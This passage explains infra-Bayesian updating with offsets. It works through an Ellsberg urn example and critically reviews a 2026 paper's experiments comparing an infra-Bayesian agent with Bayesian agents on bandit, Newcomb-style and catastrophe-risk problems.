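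Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. In place of each probability distribution μ, the agent stores a scaled distribution and an offset *b*. The value of a return *f* is

λ E_μ[*f*] + *b*

and the agent maximises the lowest such value in its set. After an observation, it removes the outcomes that can no longer happen from μ, but adds the return they would have contributed to *b*. It does not rescale each distribution separately, as Bayes' rule would. A final rescaling applies to the whole set and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

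The example of the agent that paid for a free bet on Ellsberg's urn illustrates the effect of the offset. This version has no fee, sets each prize to 1, and uses the two extreme priors in the set. The agent planned to bet on black and has just learned that the ball is not yellow.

| Prior | Remaining weight on red | Remaining weight on black | Offset from yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 other balls are yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
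| All 60 other balls are black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

A bet on black is worth 2/3 under both priors, while a bet on red is worth 1 under the first and 1/3 under the second. The agent therefore keeps to its plan and bets on black. The same method would stop the doctor from tossing a coin after learning the patient's address.

If a yellow ball had paid nothing, both offsets would be zero. A bet on black would then be worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent would choose red. So its choice depends on what it would have won in an outcome that it knows did not occur. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this dependence irrational. Infra-Bayesian updating allows it so that the agent will carry out its plans.

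### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues checked that their agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its set contains a single measure. They then tested it on two arms whose success probabilities could change at every step, within [0.3, 0.7] for the first arm and [0.4, 0.8] for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4. It can lose at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, while an agent that always pulls the first can lose 0.5. However, each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have favoured the second arm.

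Another test was a version of Newcomb's problem. An open box holds 1 dollar, and a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent chose the better option at every accuracy. The agent knew the payments and the predictor's accuracy, so the test involves no learning and concerns how an agent should evaluate policies that others can predict.

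The most informative experiment used two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without telling the agent which is which. In a "risky" world, each pull of the better arm can also cause a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from the reward. In a "safe" world, there are no catastrophes. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and planned for the worse of the two kinds of world, but it used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which. The regret figures are for runs of 100 pulls, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the better arm in a risky world.

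| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the action with the highest expected reward. Posterior sampling hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.

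In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, close to the safe-world maximum of 40 for pulling the worse arm 100 times. The agent avoids the better arm because that arm might be trapped, and pulling the worse arm gives it no evidence about whether the better arm is trapped.

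The prior also had to be very wrong to cause this much harm. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives more reward, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 minus 10 times the probability that the world is risky. The other arm's expected reward is 0.3, so the agent prefers it whenever that probability is above 4 percent. A designer who doubted the 1 percent prior could have made the agent equally cautious with a single prior of 5 percent.

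Aryal and colleagues compared their agent only with Bayesian ones. They did not test a worst-case agent that updates each prior by Bayes' rule, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the offset from that of planning for the worst. Their agent works only for problems in which the state never changes, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of pulls. They leave to future work problems with several steps, where an agent has the most opportunity to abandon a plan.
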